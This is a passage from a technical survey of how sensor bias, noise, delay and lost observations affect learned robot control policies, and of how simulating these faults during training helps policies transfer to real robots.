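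Bias is simplest to correct when the true value is known at some moment. Ma and colleagues record the force reading before each insertion, while the peg touches nothing, and subtract it from all later readings. This removes a constant bias, except for the error due to noise in the recording. It removes drift only up to that moment, so the robot has to repeat the measurement from time to time.

### What training with noise does to a policy

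A policy that trains with noisy positions learns to respond less to them. Malili measured this in two simulated tasks, with policies that learned from 200 human demonstrations each. People steer the robot towards the object, so the robot's own hand position also gives information about where the object is. The policy learns to combine the two sources, and its remaining sensitivity to the measured position, as a fraction of that of a policy trained without noise, is

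α = V / (V + s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and V is the variance of the error the policy would have if it inferred the object's position from the robot's hand alone. For diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into actions, √V was about 7 mm. Training noise of 12 mm therefore gives α = 49/(49 + 144) ≈ 0.25. Malili estimated V at one noise level and used it to predict ten sensitivities at other levels, with an average error of 0.025.

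On one task, giving the diffusion policy four past frames instead of one raised its sensitivity from 19% to 49% when it trained with 12 mm of independent noise, but only from 27% to 41% with time-correlated noise. We would expect both increases if the policy averages the frames, because averaging reduces the effect of independent noise but only slightly reduces that of correlated noise.

Malili also measured the loss in performance on clean observations. The next table gives the results for diffusion policies that had to pick up a can and place it in a bin, tested with exact positions.

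| Noise in training | None | 6 mm | 9 mm | 12 mm | 18 mm | 24 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the measured position | 100% | 53% | 35% | 25% | 14% | 9% |
| Success with exact positions | 100% | 88% | 76% | 65% | 38% | 22% |

Noise training made the diffusion policies much worse on clean observations. Even when Malili tested them with 12 mm of independent noise, none of the noise-trained versions did better on average than the version trained without noise. The simpler networks in the same study lost much less on clean observations, and on one of the two tasks noise training raised their success under noise by 17 to 30 percentage points. How much noise training hurts therefore depends heavily on the type of policy. The study used synthetic noise and only two training runs per setting, and it can't show whether low sensitivity caused the failures or only accompanied them.

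Lower sensitivity also protected against bias less than it seemed to. When Malili shifted the measured position by 10 mm for a whole episode, all 15 policies that passed the study's quality checks followed the shift more than their single-step sensitivity would suggest, and 8 followed it almost fully. This happens because the policy responds to the biased reading by moving the hand a little towards the wrong place, and the hand's new position then looks like further evidence that the object is there.

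Some noise-trained policies also reacted less to real changes. When the object really moved 10 mm, three of the simpler networks, all trained with 24 mm of noise, followed it only 60 to 81% of the way. The hand that closes a twentieth of the gap per step has a related problem, since it is steadier under noise but slower to reach an object that has moved.

Noise can also hurt reinforcement learning by making the task harder to learn. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with SAC and found that even mild observation noise greatly reduced performance on two harder tasks, a running four-legged robot and a walking humanoid. Periodically resetting the networks during training recovered some of the loss, which suggests that part of it came from impaired learning rather than from acting on noisy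 observations. They also cite a 2022 cart-and-pole experiment by Glossop and colleagues, in which policies trained with observation noise did worse than policies trained without it at every level of test noise, including none.

Making a policy less sensitive doesn't always reduce its performance on clean observations. Zhang and colleagues report that their penalty on changes in the action improved performance in several environments even without an adversary. Their method leaves the training observations exact and penalizes only the policy's response to nearby ones, so the network doesn't have to learn the task from corrupted data. All of these measurements of performance on clean observations come from simulation, so they don't show how much noise training reduces performance on a physical robot with good sensors.

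## Missing observations from dropped frames, occlusion and failed sensors

When a measurement doesn't arrive, the policy still has to act, so the software has to use a substitute. Depending on the substitute, a lost camera image can result in a longer delay, a false measurement or a less certain estimate.

### Four ways to lose an observation

| Fault | What the policy's computer receives | How software can notice |
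|---|---|---|
| Dropped frame | nothing for one or a few steps, then normal images | a gap in the timestamps or image numbers |
| Occluded object | a normal image without the object in it | the object tracker finds nothing, or jumps |
| Frozen stream | the same image again and again, sometimes with new timestamps | consecutive images match exactly, down to the pixel noise |
| Dead sensor | nothing, or a constant value, until someone repairs it | the silence or the constant value persists |

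Dropped frames usually have little to do with the task, because a busy network loses images whatever the robot is doing. Occlusion depends on the robot's motion. For example, a hand that turns an object often covers the marker that the cameras track. A test that removes images at random therefore doesn't reproduce occlusion, which tends to happen during the grasp, when the object's position matters most. The robot can sometimes end an occlusion by moving its arm or its camera, but if a sensor fails, it has to finish the task with the remaining sensors or stop.

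A frozen camera stream is the hardest failure to notice because each image looks normal on its own. A program that only checks whether messages arrive will not detect it.

### Filling the gap

With hold-last-value, the delay grows until the next measurement arrives. If a camera takes 30 images per second of an object moving at 0.5 m/s, then after ten lost frames in a row the object is 17 cm from where the policy's input places it. Held positions also corrupt any velocity computed from them. The object appears to stand still during the ten lost frames, then to move at 5.5 m/s when the next image arrives.

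Short, scattered losses add little delay. If each image has an independent probability p of going missing, the latest image the policy has is on average p/(1 − p) frames older than it would be without loss. The added age is a ninth of a frame at 10% loss and one frame at 50%.

Filling the gap with a zero is riskier, because zero is usually a possible reading. Suppose a robot's elbow is already at its target angle of 60 degrees, and the policy commands 4 degrees per second for every degree of error. If the angle reading drops to zero, the policy commands 240 degrees per second. Many systems rescale their inputs so that zero stands for the average reading in the training data. Filling with zero then usually causes a smaller error, but the policy still receives a false measurement.

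A mask flag removes this ambiguity. It is an extra input that is 1 when the reading is real and 0 when it is a filler. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues used zeros as the filler, with such flags, in their experiments. The flag only helps if the policy was trained with missing readings. If the flag was always 1 in training, the network's response to a 0 is arbitrary because it never learned what 0 means.

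The software can also fill the gap with a prediction. The Kalman filter described earlier needs only one change:

x̂(t + 1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + γ(t) L(t) [ y(t) − C x̂(t) ]

Here γ(t) is 1 if the measurement arrived and 0 if it didn't. During a gap, the filter uses its model to predict the state and doesn't correct the prediction. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) derives this rule by replacing each missing measurement with a dummy one and letting its noise grow without limit, so that it has no influence on the estimate. If a missing measurement is recorded as zero and not flagged, the filter gives that zero as much weight as a real measurement.

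The correction strength L now changes with time. After a long gap the estimate is less certain, so the filter corrects it more strongly when the next measurement arrives.

### How many measurements an unstable system needs

Prediction works only while the prediction errors stay small, and on an unstable system they grow. Sinopoli and colleagues prove that there is a threshold for how often measurements must arrive. Let λ be the probability that a measurement arrives, independently at each step, and let a be the factor by which the fastest-growing error grows per step. The average squared error of the estimate can stay bounded only if

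λ > 1 − 1/a²

For a system with one variable, the reasoning is short:

1. A lost measurement multiplies the squared error by a², and new disturbances add a little more.
2. A measurement that arrives brings the expected squared error back below a fixed limit, however large it had become.
3. A gap of k losses therefore multiplies the squared error by about a²ᵏ, and it has probability (1 − λ)ᵏ.
4. The contribution of such gaps to the average is proportional to [(1 − λ)a²]ᵏ. If (1 − λ)a² is below 1, long gaps contribute less and less. Otherwise their contributions add up without limit.

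The upright stick from the section on delay has one unstable mode, in which errors grow at a rate of √10 per second. The threshold is exact for systems with only one unstable mode.

| Images per second | 50 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error growth per image (a) | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.88 |
| Smallest fraction that must arrive | 12% | 19% | 47% | 72% |
| Arriving images per second at the threshold | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 |

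A faster camera can lose a much larger fraction of its images before the Kalman filter's average squared error grows without limit, but the number of images that must arrive each second changes far less. On a linear system with Gaussian noise, no neural network can lower that number by using memory, because no estimator has a smaller average squared error than the Kalman filter.

An engineer should aim for an arrival rate above the threshold, because the estimation error is still large near it. At 50 images per second, Sinopoli and colleagues' lower bound implies that the root-mean-square error in the stick's unstable mode is at least nine times the disturbance of a single step when 13% of images arrive, and at least 1.5 times when 50% arrive. In one of their simulations, raising the arrival rate from just below the threshold to just above it cut the estimation error about a thousandfold.

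The threshold also assumes that the filter adapts its correction to the gaps. If errors grow by 25% per step, for example, the adaptive filter needs 36% of the measurements. A filter that keeps the fixed correction strength suited to a sensor without losses needs about 45%, according to their formula. The same problem could affect a policy that learned, with no measurements missing, how strongly to react to its sensors.

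With several unstable modes, the formula gives only a lower limit, and the threshold may be higher. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, prove that slightly irregular sampling times almost always bring the threshold down to that limit, so some jitter can help.

An average can also be infinite because of gaps that almost never happen. For the stick, a prediction error takes about 36 images at 50 per second to grow tenfold. The probability of losing the next 36 images in a row is about 1% if 12% of images arrive, and about one in 70 billion if 50% arrive. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, therefore study the probability that the error stays below a chosen limit. For a robot that works for an hour at a time, this probability is usually more useful than the average.

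Slow tasks with stationary objects have no such threshold. The last known position of a cup on a table, for example, remains correct until something moves the cup.

### Why bursts do more harm than scattered losses

The fraction of lost images is of little use without the length of the gaps. Suppose a camera takes 50 images per second and loses 50 of the 250 images in a five-second task. It could lose every fifth image or a full second of images at once.

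| | Every fifth image | One gap of 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| Time between images across a gap | 40 ms | 1.02 s |
| Average added age with hold-last-value | 4 ms | 102 ms |
| Growth of the stick's prediction error across a gap | 1.13 times | 25 times |

The loss rate is 20% in both cases, but the burst adds about 25 times as much delay on average. During a long gap, the last received image gets older with each lost image, and on an unstable system the error also grows exponentially.

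In a later paper with the same main title, Mo and Sinopoli (2012) analyse the filter when losses come in bursts. They use the Gilbert–Elliott channel, a model in which the connection switches at random between a good and a bad state. The earlier four-step argument applies to the bad state alone. If the connection recovers with probability q at each step, an outage of k steps has probability proportional to (1 − q)ᵏ, so the average squared error can stay bounded only if q > 1 − 1/a².

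For the stick at 50 images per second, q must exceed 12%, so the average outage must be shorter than about 8.4 images, or 170 ms. This limit applies no matter how rarely outages begin. A connection that loses only 1% of its images exceeds the limit if its outages average ten images, while one that loses 50% of its images independently is well within it. Rare outages may cause no trouble for months, so an engineer would also want to know how often a dangerously long one occurs.

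### Policies trained with failing sensors

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues tested learned policies under a failure process with two layers. Each sensor switches at random between working and failed, and so does each group of sensors, as if the group shared a cable or power supply. A reading gets through only if both the sensor and its group are working. There were three groups, with these probabilities per step:

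| | Fails if working | Recovers if failed | Fraction of time working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 1% | 90% | 98.9% |
| Group | 55% | 90% | 62.1% |
| Both together | – | – | 61.4% |

If the groups fail independently, all three work at once in about 24% of steps, and all three are down in about 5%.

The policies were trained by reinforcement learning on the HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant robots in the MuJoCo simulator. Each network was trained for one million steps with eight random seeds, once with all sensors working and once with the failures. The tests therefore measured how well policies cope with failures included in their training, not with unfamiliar ones.

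The failures lowered rewards for every type of network. The memoryless network lost the most reward on average, particularly on Hopper and Walker2d. Recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from step to step, sometimes did slightly better but more often had many runs with very low rewards. A plain transformer, which can access each past observation separately, had the highest median reward on all four robots. UniTS, a transformer that processes each sensor's history separately before combining them, did poorly throughout.

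Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that missing readings disturb a recurrent network's running summary, whereas the transformer can use whichever past readings are present. The experiment didn't directly test this explanation, though it is plausible. All the networks also shared one set of training parameters, which may have suited some better than others.

The failures in the paper are very short, although it describes them as persistent. With a 90% chance of recovery at each step, a group's average outage lasts 1.1 steps, and only one outage in 10,000 lasts five steps or more. Outages would be longer, averaging 1.6 steps, if each reading failed independently at the same overall rate. When a reading was missing, an earlier one from the same group was therefore almost always available from one or two steps before. The results show that a transformer can fill in frequent brief gaps, but they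 are little evidence of how it would handle losing a camera for a second.

The paper's theory does allow for long outages. The bound on average lost reward, given earlier, depends on how often each sensor works and not on how long it stays down. Outage length enters a second term, which limits how far a single run can fall below the average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra loss is at most

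C × min{ √(2τ ln(2/δ) / (1 − γ²)) + (4/3) τ ln(2/δ), 1/(1 − γ) }

C is the largest loss a single step can cause, and τ is roughly the number of steps before the starting condition of the robot and its sensors stops mattering. Longer outages increase τ. With the paper's γ of 0.99 and 95% confidence, the bound reaches its cap of 100 × C once τ is about nine steps. At that cap, the bound allows for the largest possible loss at every step.

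The proof assumes that sensor readings are bounded, that the policy and its expected future reward change smoothly, and that the influence of the starting condition fades quickly. It also assumes that a sensor's failures are independent of the robot's state. This excludes occlusion, and it is doubtful for long outages too, because the longer a sensor has been down, the further the robot may have strayed. Bad states and failed sensors therefore tend to occur together. Under the independence assumption, the average omits this effect, which is where the stick's losses were largest.

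### Stopping or carrying on during a gap

A robot can also respond to a gap by stopping until it receives a new observation. This seems cautious, but it can cost more than the missing information. Zhuang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control*, trained policies by imitation on ten difficult tasks from Meta-World, a simulated test suite for robot arms. Their long-horizon policy, MGP-Long, works as follows:

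1. It plans nearly the whole episode from the first observations.
2. The robot executes the next 12 actions.
3. When a new observation arrives, the policy scores how likely each remaining part of the plan now is, and rewrites the least likely 70%.
4. If no observation arrives, the robot carries on with the existing plan.

The two policies used for comparison plan only a few actions ahead. MGP-Short is from the same family as the policy being tested, and DP3 is a diffusion policy that takes 3D point clouds as input. When an observation went missing, both held the arm still until the next one arrived. The last column of the table gives results for versions of each design that plan the whole episode at the start and use no further observations.

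| Average success | Nothing missing | 35% missing | Start only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP3 | 43.5% | 20.0% | 26.9% |
| MGP-Short | 48.9% | 20.5% | 34.0% |
| MGP-Long | 56.3% | 52.5% | 34.0% |

The short-horizon policies did worse with 65% of their observations than the versions that ignored all observations after the start. Missing information alone can't easily explain this, so most of the harm probably came from the arm stopping. Stopping uses up time, and Zhuang and colleagues point out that a motionless arm also produces a series of nearly identical point clouds, unlike anything in the demonstrations.

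The comparison therefore varies both the policy and its response to a gap in observations. A fairer test would let the short-horizon policies finish their remaining planned actions before stopping.

The paper also defines the 35% inconsistently. One passage defines it as the chance of a loss at each control cycle, and another as the chance that an attempt has any missing observations. The results fit only the first definition. If 65% of attempts had lost nothing, DP3's success rate would have been at least 65% of its original rate, or about 28%, but it was 20%.

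With 70% of observations missing, MGP-Long succeeded in 51.4% of attempts. A 200-step episode has about 17 planning cycles, so the policy received roughly five observations after the start, which is apparently enough for these tasks. On the five tasks rated "hard", it succeeded in 46.2% of attempts at this loss rate, compared with 48.0% when no observations were missing but it updated its plan only every 36 actions.

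The objects in these tasks stay still until the robot moves them. In five other tasks with moving objects or obstacles, the version that planned once and took no further observations succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 43.6% for MGP-Long. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test moving objects with missing observations, so the small loss in the table may not apply when objects move.

In a test on a real arm, MGP-Long had to put a towel into one of two baskets. A light at the start showed which basket was correct and then went out. The robot succeeded in 96% of 25 attempts, and the rate was the same when observations went missing during the motion. It could lose almost any later image without harm, but without the first images, which showed the light, it would have had to guess the basket.

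### When a loss matters

Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025), in *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, measured how the harm depends on the moment of loss. They used policies that plan several actions ahead and ran each one from the same simulated state in two ways. In one run it received every observation. In the other it received none for h steps, during which the robot carried out the existing plan, and then received them normally again. The difference in total reward is the value of the observations in that window. Repeating this for windows of 1 to 100 steps gives a curve for each state, and the curves had three typical shapes:

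- Flat: the loss costs almost nothing. This was common when the robot placed a nut on a peg or a coffee pod in a machine.
- Gradual: every further step costs a little more. This happened when the robot pushed a T-shaped block, because small contact errors accumulated.
- Stepped: the cost jumps when the gap covers a critical moment.

The effect of a gap's timing was clearest in a task where a cup has to catch a ball. Around step 20 of the run examined, the ball reached a point from which it was bound to land in the cup. A gap in observations that began before this point and continued past it hurt performance, while a gap that began afterwards had no effect. Two runs with equally long gaps could therefore have opposite outcomes, and a loss rate averaged over the episode would not show why.

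In three of the seven tasks, all with a robot arm at a table, the policies did nearly as well with only the first observation, even when threading a needle through a small hole. In a deterministic world, a policy with a perfect model can compute the later states itself, as it can with a known delay. Krishna and colleagues confirmed this in a small grid world, where observations helped more when random moves were more common or the policy's model was less accurate.

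These simulations were nearly ideal, with exact and instant observations. A policy balancing a pole could go without observations for about 70 steps, or 0.7 seconds, with almost no loss in performance, because nothing disturbed the pole. With exact positions, the policy could manage on a tenth of the observations, but when it had to estimate the pole's position from camera images, observing less often reduced its reward at every rate tested. Success through long gaps in such a simulator is therefore weak evidence of how a policy would perform on a real robot.

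In a more realistic simulation, a four-legged robot climbed onto crates 10 to 25 cm high while its depth camera sometimes supplied old images. Its joint and balance sensors kept working, and its training had included old depth images. For crates higher than 20 cm, the depth image was critical just before the climb but added little once one foot was on the crate. The robot could climb crates below 15 cm without recent depth images. An engineer who knows when an observation is critical can place the robot, the cameras and any backup sensor so that the observation is least likely to be lost then.

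### Leaving out cameras in training

A policy that always had two cameras in training may rely entirely on one of them. Camera dropout discourages this by removing a camera from some training examples. *La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a compact policy on the features of a pretrained video encoder. Each eligible camera had a 10% chance of being removed, and at least one always remained.

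The two policies were tested on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, cameras and images. One was trained with dropout of only the wrist camera, and the other with dropout of either camera.

| Success on LIBERO-Plus | Wrist camera only | Either camera |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 42.0% | 67.1% |
| Changed camera viewpoint | 11.4% | 43.8% |

The first policy probably learned to depend on the other camera, which was never missing in training, and so failed when that camera's image changed. But the second policy also trained with more dropout overall, averaging 0.19 missing cameras per example instead of 0.10. Each result comes from a single training run, and both policies trained with some dropout.

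In the final version, which was also trained on altered images and had an adapted encoder, removing camera dropout lowered overall success on LIBERO-Plus by only 4.0 points, from 79.5% to 75.5%. Removing the image alterations lowered it by 13.0 points. Removing camera dropout hardly changed success on the clean images of ordinary LIBERO. However, the sensor-noise tests corrupted images without removing a camera, so the 67.1% doesn't show how well the policy would work with a dead camera.

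## Simulating delay, noise and loss during training

Camera dropout prepares a policy for one fault by including that fault in the training data. In a simulator, an engineer can do the same for every term of the observation formula, because the program stores the true state and can pass it to the policy late, altered or not at all. This deliberate corruption of the observations, known as injection, changes only what passes between the physics engine and the policy.

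### The injection algorithm

At the start of each episode, the program draws a latency and a bias for every sensor, and a delay for the actions. It then repeats these steps:

1. After every physics step, it stores the true value of each measured quantity, along with the time.
2. At each control step, it subtracts each sensor's latency from the current time, which gives the time of capture.
3. For joint angles and positions, it interpolates between the two stored values on either side of that time. For a camera, it takes the latest image from before that time.
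4. It adds the episode's bias and a new draw of noise.
5. It draws at random whether the measurement gets through. If not, it reuses the last value that did.
6. It passes the results to the policy, which computes an action.
7. It puts the action in a queue with the time at which it should take effect. Until then, the robot carries out the earlier action.

The program has to add noise before it simulates loss. When a real robot repeats the previous reading in place of a lost one, the copy is exact, including its noise. If the program added new noise to each copy, the policy could average the copies and get a more accurate measurement than the real sensor would give.

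The training program also has to compute velocities the way the robot does. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) describes a robot that computes joint velocities from the difference between consecutive positions, and its training program did the same instead of using the simulator's exact velocities. UniLab's *Latency Budget*, a documentation page for a robot simulator, advises against delaying commands and reference motions on the robot unless they were also delayed during training.

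### One control step with numbers

Suppose the physics runs in steps of 5 ms and the policy in steps of 20 ms. An object slides along a rail at 0.5 m/s while one of the robot's joints turns at 1 radian per second. For this episode, the program has drawn latencies of 47 ms for the object tracker and 12 ms for the joint sensor. The simulation time is 1.000 s.

The tracker's time of capture is 0.953 s. The program has stored positions of 475.0 mm at 0.950 s and 477.5 mm at 0.955 s, so it interpolates to 476.5 mm. The rest is addition:

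| | Object position | Joint angle |
|---|---|---|
| True value now | 500.0 mm | 0.600 rad |
| True value at the time of capture | 476.5 mm | 0.588 rad |
| With the episode's bias | 480.5 mm | 0.598 rad |
| With this step's noise | 479.0 mm | 0.596 rad |

The policy therefore receives an object position that is 21 mm behind the true one. If this measurement had been lost, the policy would have received the previous measurement again, which is about 10 mm further behind.

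The action delay in this episode is 15 ms, so the new action takes effect at 1.015 s. The physics engine runs three steps with the old action and one with the new one before the next control step begins. The total delay from the object's position to the robot's response is 47 + 15 = 62 ms.

### What to draw per episode and what per step

If an error stays constant during a run on the real robot, the program should sample it once per episode. Such errors include calibration offsets, each sensor's typical latency and a camera's frame rate. The program should sample flicker, jitter and lost frames at every step.

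A simulated calibration offset should stay fixed within an episode and vary between episodes. If the program redrew the offset at every step, a policy with memory could learn to average it away, which doesn't work on the robot because the real offset doesn't change from step to step. Using the same offset or latency in every episode is also a mistake, because the policy then learns to correct for that one value.

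Redrawing the whole latency at every step can also put observations out of order. If the latency jumps from 20 to 60 ms between two control steps that are 20 ms apart, the second observation is from 20 ms before the first, and a moving object appears to go backwards. A real receiver would discard the older message, so the simulated one should too. Independent losses at each step rarely produce a gap of more than a few frames, so the program has to simulate longer outages by sampling when they start and how long they last.

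### Why the value network can keep the true state

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value network, or critic, alongside the policy. The value network predicts future reward, and the algorithm makes an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted. The robot runs only the policy, so the value network can take anything the simulator stores as input.

Suppose a late observation shows a block resting in a robot hand, but the block has already begun to fall. The policy takes a harmless action, and the drop incurs a 20-point penalty. A value network that received the same late observation might have predicted a gain of 10, so the algorithm would treat the action as 30 points worse than expected and discourage it. A value network that received the true state would have predicted a loss of nearly 20, and the algorithm would hardly have changed the policy. These mistaken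 penalties average out over many episodes, but training needs fewer episodes without them.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, tested a version of this on a simulated arm that had to stack blocks using camera images. The policy learned to stack when the value network received the true positions and velocities, but only to lift when the value network received images. The experiment compared true states with images rather than exact measurements with noisy ones, but the reasoning is the same. The practice is still in use in *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), which describes training a humanoid robot with noise only in the policies' observations.

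### Early results on a quadruped and an arm

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained policies for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. Their first simulator had no latency and no accurate motor model, and the real robot fell over immediately. After they added both, a galloping policy reached 1.18 m/s on the real robot, compared with 1.34 m/s in simulation, and a trotting policy reached 0.60 m/s, compared with 0.50 m/s in simulation. Because they added both at once, these results don't separate the effect of latency from that of the motor model.

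Zhu and colleagues used a robot arm that needed a new action 20 times per second, but they gave the policy new joint readings only 10 times per second and new images only 5 times per second. Each image was therefore 200 ms old when the next one replaced it, not counting other latency.

They had also noticed that the real arm often carried out actions late, by amounts that varied a lot. To imitate this, they continued training with "action dropping". Each new action had a 50% chance of being carried out, and otherwise the arm repeated its previous action. The action being carried out was therefore one step (50 ms) old on average, and at least 200 ms old one time in 16.

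On the real arm, the policy lifted a block in 12 of 25 attempts without action dropping and in 16 of 25 with it. This is weak evidence that action dropping helps, because a difference of this size would appear about two times in five if it had no effect. The block started from five places, and at one of them action dropping reduced the successes from three in five attempts to none. The policy with action dropping had also trained for longer.

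### OpenAI's robot hand

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used a much fuller recipe. Their team at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand in simulation to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. A motion-capture system tracked markers on the fingertips, and the policy chose an action every 80 ms. Besides randomizing the physics, they simulated these faults:

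- **Bias and noise.** The block's position had a per-episode bias with a standard deviation of 5 mm and per-step noise of 1 mm. For the fingertips, the values were 1 mm and 2 mm.
- **Lost markers.** From time to time, a fingertip reading froze for one second. It also froze whenever another finger or the block came too close to the marker.
- **Action delay.** At the start of each episode, every actuator had a 50% chance of receiving all its commands one control step late.
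- **Random step timing.** Each physics step lasted 8 ms plus a small random amount, which made the average control step between about 81 and 88 ms long, depending on the episode.

The rule for nearby fingers makes occlusion happen at the same moments as on the real hand. The action delay differs between actuators, with half of them on average responding 80 ms after the others. The team left the hand's touch and joint-angle sensors out of the policy's observations because their errors would have been hard to model.

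To find out which randomizations mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained policies that each lacked one group of them. They gave each policy ten trials on the real hand and counted how many orientations in a row the hand reached before it dropped the block, ran out of time or got to 50.

| Training | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13 | 18.8 | 1–50 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 1–45 |
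| No physics randomization | 2 | 3.5 | 1–7 |
| No unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 | 0–16 |
| No randomization at all | 0 | 1.1 | 0–6 |
| Everything, camera pose estimates | 11.5 | 15.2 | 1–46 |
| No observation noise, camera pose estimates | 3.5 | 5.9 | 0–20 |

The fall from 13 to 2 doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because the experiment removed all the "unmodelled effects" together. These included action delays, frozen markers, noise in the actions, slack in the hand's tendons and random pushes on the block, and any of them could have caused most of the drop. The paper doesn't assign the random step timing to any group.

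The ten trials vary so much that the medians can mislead. With motion capture, if we pair every trial of the full recipe with every trial of the policy trained without observation noise, the full recipe wins about 54% of the pairings, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The team attributes this small difference to the very low noise in their motion capture. Against the policy trained without unmodelled effects, the full recipe wins 85%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100.

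The camera results fall in between. Position estimates from real camera images were off by about 9 mm on average, while the motion-capture system is accurate to about 0.02 mm. Noise in training should therefore help more with the cameras, and removing it does lower the median from 11.5 to 3.5. The full recipe wins about 74% of these pairings. A gap like this would arise by chance roughly one time in 12, so the result is plausible but not secure. Each row also comes from a single trained policy, so more trials on the hand can't show how much the result would change if the team repeated the training.

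Even with the full training recipe, the policy did much worse on the real hand than in simulation, where it reached a median of 50. Versions of the policy without memory did much worse still on the real hand.

### Separate delays for images and joint readings

The OpenAI recipe delayed the actions but did not set a separate latency for each sensor. *Vision-Guided Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Wild with Multi-Modal Delay Randomization* (Imai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave each kind of sensor its own delay. The robot was a Unitree A1, which has four legs, with a depth camera on its head. Its joint sensors delivered a reading every 2.5 ms and its camera an image about every 33 ms. The policy network took 40 ms to run with images and 4 ms without them.

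For the joint and balance readings, they drew a random latency of up to 40 ms at the start of each episode and interpolated between stored values. For the camera, they stored the last 16 images, one from each 40 ms control step, and divided them into four groups of four. The policy received one image chosen at random from each group, so its newest image was between 0 and 120 ms old and the spacing between images varied.

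Choosing a stored image works better than interpolating between two. If a pixel shows a box 1 m away in one depth image and open ground 5 m away in the next, interpolating halfway between them produces a surface at 3 m, where there is nothing. In a simulated test with moving obstacles, a policy trained on randomly chosen images travelled 11.4 units of distance, compared with 7.1 for one trained on interpolated images.

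In the same test, training with a fixed delay did not reduce contact with obstacles as training with randomized delays did. The fixed-delay policy travelled 9.9 units but spent 546 time steps in contact with obstacles, compared with 84 for the policy trained with randomized delays and 402 for the one trained with no delay.

On the real robot, Imai and colleagues compared randomized delays with no delay in four outdoor settings:

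| | Few boxes | Many boxes | Moving box | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, relative to training without delay | 1.9 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Collisions per run, trained without delay | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Collisions per run, trained with random delays | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The robot went much further with about the same number of collisions per run. This is better evidence about delay than the OpenAI ablation, because the comparison varies only the timing of the observations. However, it can't separate the camera's delay from the joints' delay, and it covers one robot.

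The team also simulated missing data within an image. On the robot, software filled every missing depth value with the maximum distance of 10 m, so in training they set 3 to 30 random pixels of each image to 10 m.

### Widening the ranges automatically

All of these recipes need someone to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, the real robot may fall outside them. If they are too wide from the start, the policy may never learn the task. Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, let the training program adjust the ranges for a robot hand that turned a cube, using a method that OpenAI had introduced earlier:

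1. Each setting starts with a narrow range.
2. In 40% of the simulated hands, the program fixes one setting at the edge of its current range and draws the others at random.
3. After 256 episodes at that edge, it takes the average number of orientations reached in a row.
4. If the average is above 20, it widens the range. If the average is below 5, it narrows the range.

The policy trained with three kinds of delay, and the program found these ranges for them:

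| | Starting range | Final range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that the cube's pose repeats | 0–5% | 0–47% |
| Control steps between new poses | 1 | 1–6 |
| Chance per step that the action repeats | 0–5% | 0–31% |
| Constant action latency, in control steps | 0 | 0–1.5 |

By the end of training, the policy could cope with receiving a new cube pose only once every 200 ms, or about six control steps of 33 ms each. The real camera system delivered one every 67 ms. Handa and colleagues also replaced the pose with a random one in up to 30% of the steps, because the camera system occasionally reported the cube in the wrong place and they didn't want these errors to corrupt the policy's memory.

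On three different days, the real hand averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 consecutive orientations with automatic ranges, and 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0 with manually chosen ranges. The automatic ranges also covered friction, joint stiffness and motor strength, so the improvement isn't due to the sensor settings alone. The method tests the limit of only one range at a time, so a policy may pass at the longest action latency and at the slowest camera rate but fail when both occur together.

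### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on walking robots routinely simulates delay during training. The most direct test is in *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025), which describes a humanoid that walks to objects and reaches for them. The paper reports that simulating delay in training was essential to stop the real robot from shaking, which fits the earlier analysis of delay in control loops. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) likewise describes randomizing joint friction and actuator delay as indispensable for Bolt, a small two-legged robot. Both accounts are qualitative, so they support simulating delay but don't show how much difference it made.

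The simulated delays vary widely. *Booster Gym* (2025) measured the communication latency of its humanoid and then trained with delays of 0 to 20 ms between sensor and actuator. The humanoid with sensors on its feet trained with delays of 0 to 10 ms, along with constant offsets of up to 0.01 radians in its joint angles. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 10 time steps. The length of that delay depends on the length of a step, since ten steps take 50 ms if each lasts 5 ms and 200 ms if each lasts 20 ms.

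*HiLo* (2025) uses a different model of delay, intended for motors that respond slowly when the legs carry a heavy load. The target that the motors receive is a mixture of the previous target and the new action:

new target = (1 − β) × previous target + β × action

with β drawn between 0 and 1. If β stays at 0.25, for example, the target covers only 58% of a change after three steps. A pure delay would deliver the whole change at once, only later.

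For robot hands, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Visual-Tactile Dexterous Manipulation From Human Videos with Simulated Interaction*, give a detailed recipe. Their system, Dex-X, controls an arm and hand with 29 joints at 30 steps per second. In training, the estimate of the object's pose had

- a latency of two steps, or 67 ms;
- position noise of 8 mm at every step;
- a constant position bias of up to 5 cm along each axis;
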